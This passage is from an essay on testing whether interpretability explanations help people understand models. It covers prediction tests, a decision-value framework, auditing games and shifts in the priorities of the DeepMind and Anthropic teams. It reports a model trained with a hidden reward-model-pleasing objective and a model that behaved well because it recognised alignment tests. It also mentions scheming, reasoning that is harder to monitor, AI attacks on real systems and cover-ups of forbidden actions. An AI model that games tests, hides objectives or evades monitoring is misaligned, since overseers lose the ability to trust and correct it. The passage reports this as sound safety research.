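The diagram raised the reader's score by 10 points overall, and by 70 points on the 20 questions where common sense fails. On the other questions, it lowered the score by 5 points, perhaps by making obvious answers seem doubtful. A study that reported only the overall gain would hide both effects.

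If researchers choose the difficult questions by taking those the baseline group got wrong, some will be questions on which that group was just unlucky, and the same people would do better on them a second time. Using a separate pilot group to choose the questions avoids this.

Even a large gain on such questions could have a shallow cause. A reader might notice that interventions on small boxes rarely change the model's top output, and apply this rule without following any arrows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing any interpretability finding against explicit alternative accounts of the computation, and the same approach would work for testing readers. Before choosing the questions, researchers could list the shallow rules and rival mechanisms that a reader might have in mind, then include questions on which these lead to different answers. A good score would then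 be evidence that the reader was not relying on any of the listed alternatives, though the reader could still be relying on one that nobody had thought of.

### Knowing the mechanism without getting the answer

Someone who fully understands long multiplication can still get 4,873 × 6,291 wrong. The same may have happened to some participants in the study by Slack and colleagues, who had a complete small network on paper but did no better than guessing after one input changed. Their score does not show whether they misunderstood the network or made arithmetic mistakes.

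One remedy is to ask about single steps. Mistakes accumulate from step to step, so readers can score much worse on questions about the final output than on questions about individual steps.

Another option is to give the reader a calculator. The reader decides which values to combine and how, and the calculator must do only the sums. If it worked out the model's output from the whole diagram, a reader who understood nothing would get the right answer, and the score would measure the quality of the diagram.

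A reader could know every link in a circuit and still wrongly expect the output to change when one part is removed, because another part can make up for the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do. Questions about single links would miss this mistake, so a test also needs questions about the whole circuit. Using both kinds can show that the reader's trouble lies in combining the links.

Some useful knowledge may not help people predict a model's output. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues found that word lists helped people change a model's verdicts on hotel reviews. If they had measured only how well people guessed those verdicts, they would have dismissed the lists as useless.

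### Predictions and decisions

People sometimes use explanations to decide whether to accept an AI system's advice. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether easier measurements could show how well explanations help people make such decisions. In the proxy task, people used explanations to predict the AI's decision. In the actual task, people made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the actual task. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people performed either, even on the decisions they had just made.

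Predicting an AI's answer is a different task from judging whether the answer is right, so a person can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Someone who predicts it perfectly and always follows its advice will be right 80 times. Someone who cannot predict it at all, but spots half of its mistakes and never rejects a correct answer, will be right 90 times. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing two weights made people better at predicting a model but worse at correcting its mistake.

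It is less clear how far this applies to circuit explanations. A doctor using an AI assistant wants to know what is wrong with the patient, and the AI's opinion is only a means to that end. Someone auditing a language model wants to know what the model will do in untried circumstances, so prediction is a large part of the job. The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues are a good reason to check whether prediction scores carry over to auditing, but not strong evidence that they won't.

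### Calculating what an explanation could be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proposed a way to judge explanations entirely by the decisions they improve. A decision problem in their framework has an unknown state of the world, a set of possible actions, a score for each combination of state and action, and a probability for each state. The best expected score with some information *V* is:

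*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [max over actions *a* of E(score of *a* | *v*)]

*R*(*V*) is the average score a perfect reasoner would expect if it chose the action with the highest expected score for each piece of information *v* it might see. The value of the information is *R*(*V*) minus the best expected score without it.

One example from Guo and colleagues is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing nothing scores a fixed amount, say 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease, a doctor with no further information does best by doing nothing, which scores 0.5. A doctor who knew which patients had the disease would order biopsies only for them, for an average score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2. Using real hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated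 that the available information was worth about 0.12.

They then proved that an explanation computed by a program from the input and the model's output has no value to a perfect reasoner who already has both, because it contains no information the reasoner lacks. Such an explanation can help people only because they reason imperfectly. They may overlook information in the input, or choose badly even when their beliefs are accurate.

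If an explanation is useful partly because it saves people hard mental work, allowing calculators in a prediction test could make it look worthless, because the calculator would save people without the explanation that work too.

The framework separates three quantities. The theoretical value is how much a perfect reasoner could gain from the input. The complementary value is how much of this gain people miss when they decide without help. The behavioural value is how much people's scores change when they receive the explanation. The explanation gain in a prediction test is a behavioural value for one decision problem, where the unknown state is the model's output and a correct prediction scores 1. Guo and colleagues criticise researchers who treat predicting a model's output as evidence of understanding without asking what the explanation is for. Their mathematics applies equally well to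 prediction tests, so the disagreement is about which problems are worth setting.

They applied the framework to two earlier experiments with people. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Heatmaps from LIME raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and similar example reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). But sham heatmaps, which highlighted words at random, raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The intervals overlap so much that the real highlights may have helped little or no more than the random ones. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People could already read the reviews, and most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people hadn't already used in their own judgements.

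### A simulated audit

Guo and colleagues also tried the framework on mechanistic interpretability. They trained two language models to classify online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. An auditor saw a comment along with the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder, and had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model, and no people took part. Its accuracy did not improve on average with one or two features, but it rose by 2 points with three, 3 points with four and 4 points with five. Three features already contained almost all the information a perfect reasoner would have needed, so the explanations were informative but Qwen3-14B used them badly.

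If people gain 4 points from a circuit diagram, an ordinary prediction score cannot show whether the diagram contains only 4 points' worth of information or much more that they failed to extract. In the first case researchers need a more informative diagram, and in the second they need a clearer layout or more training for readers. The experiment usefully demonstrates how to tell the two cases apart, but its small gains are weak evidence about human auditors.

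### The auditing game

People did take part in a more realistic audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Reward models are programs that grade a model's answers during training, and they sometimes give bad answers high scores by mistake. The language model learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when the high score was a mistake. Four teams of researchers, unaware of this training, then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes.

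The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, writing prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders to find relevant features.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites the game as a measurable task that is fundamentally about understanding a model. The organisers know the answer, so a team needs more than a feeling that it understands the model to succeed. The game is also much closer than a two-option question to what auditors would have to do with a suspicious model.

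The game is weak evidence for interpretability in particular. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. There were also only four teams. If access had no effect and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a 25% chance that it was the team with the least access. The game shows that skilled people with inside access can uncover an objective like this and that interpretability tools can be part of a successful search, but not how often a team with the same access and no such tools would have failed.

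Finding that out would require many more teams. Researchers could give every team the weights and the training data, and give interpretability tools to a random half. If the tools raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, researchers would need about 55 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the calculation used for the illustrative study. A prediction test produces data much faster, because one person can answer 20 questions in the time a team needs to produce a single success or failure. Combining the two might work better than either alone. After an audit, each team could predict how the model would respond to new prompts, which would show how much the teams that missed the objective had still learned.

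AI agents can play auditing games in large numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that describes a model's internal activity in sentences. One language model writes the description, a second tries to reconstruct the activity from it, and the researchers train both to make the reconstruction accurate. Agents with this tool did better than agents with other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data. This is better evidence than the human game that an interpretability tool can itself contribute to an audit, but it doesn't show what people would learn from the same descriptions.

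Barez and colleagues note that programs that describe internal activity in sentences can infer the original input and base the explanation on that, instead of describing what the activity represents. A reader might then predict well from an explanation that reveals little about the mechanism.

### Two teams change their priorities

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its reasons were that progress had been disappointing and that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, such as long chains of reasoning by large models in complicated environments. Another reason was that models had begun to show behaviours worth studying directly, including signs of scheming and the ability to recognise tests.

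Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately a small number of active features could reconstruct a model's internal activity. The team now says it learned little from these scores about what the features were good for, and it learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

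Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found a direction associated with this recognition by comparing the model's internal activity on one pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They repaired the test without needing to read a circuit diagram or having anything close to a full account of the model. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method.

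Prediction is still needed. As the DeepMind team points out, it is hard to be sure that such a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test and not from a side effect of the intervention. A researcher who thinks reduced awareness is the cause can predict what should happen in other situations and check.

The essay recommends such predictions as a test of understanding. If a single direction in a model's activity controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. If researchers know why a model behaves deceptively, they should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops it. DeepMind calls such exercises "proxy tasks" because they stand in for work on future models. Buçinca and colleagues used the same term for predicting an AI's output, which they contrasted with making real decisions. In DeepMind's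 examples, the researchers who formed the hypothesis also make the predictions, as in Anthropic's checks of its own attribution graphs.

One critic of the new direction, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would prove useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that pursuing practical scores will drive out the pursuit of understanding, because the methods that survive will be those that beat simple alternatives, whether or not they explain anything. The DeepMind team also warns that people can learn to do well on a task without solving the underlying problem. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could pass its test but miss strategic deception. A prediction test on unfamiliar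 cases would be one way to notice such a failure.

Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

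One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says such incidents call for investigations into their causes and clear public explanations.

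If both teams keep to these plans, complete circuit diagrams may become a smaller part of what readers have to understand, and tests that work only with attribution graphs could become less useful. Readers would still need to be tested, because an explanation of an incident has to make sense to managers, regulators and the public, who cannot inspect the model themselves and may have to decide whether it is safe to use again. Researchers could ask these readers the same kind of counterfactual question that the Dallas diagram raises. For example, if the explanation is that a model attacked a real system because it believed it was in a simulation, they could ask whether the model would have attacked if the prompt had said that the system was real. Investigators could run the altered prompt and compare the answers of people who had read the explanation with those of people who had read only a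 description of the incident.
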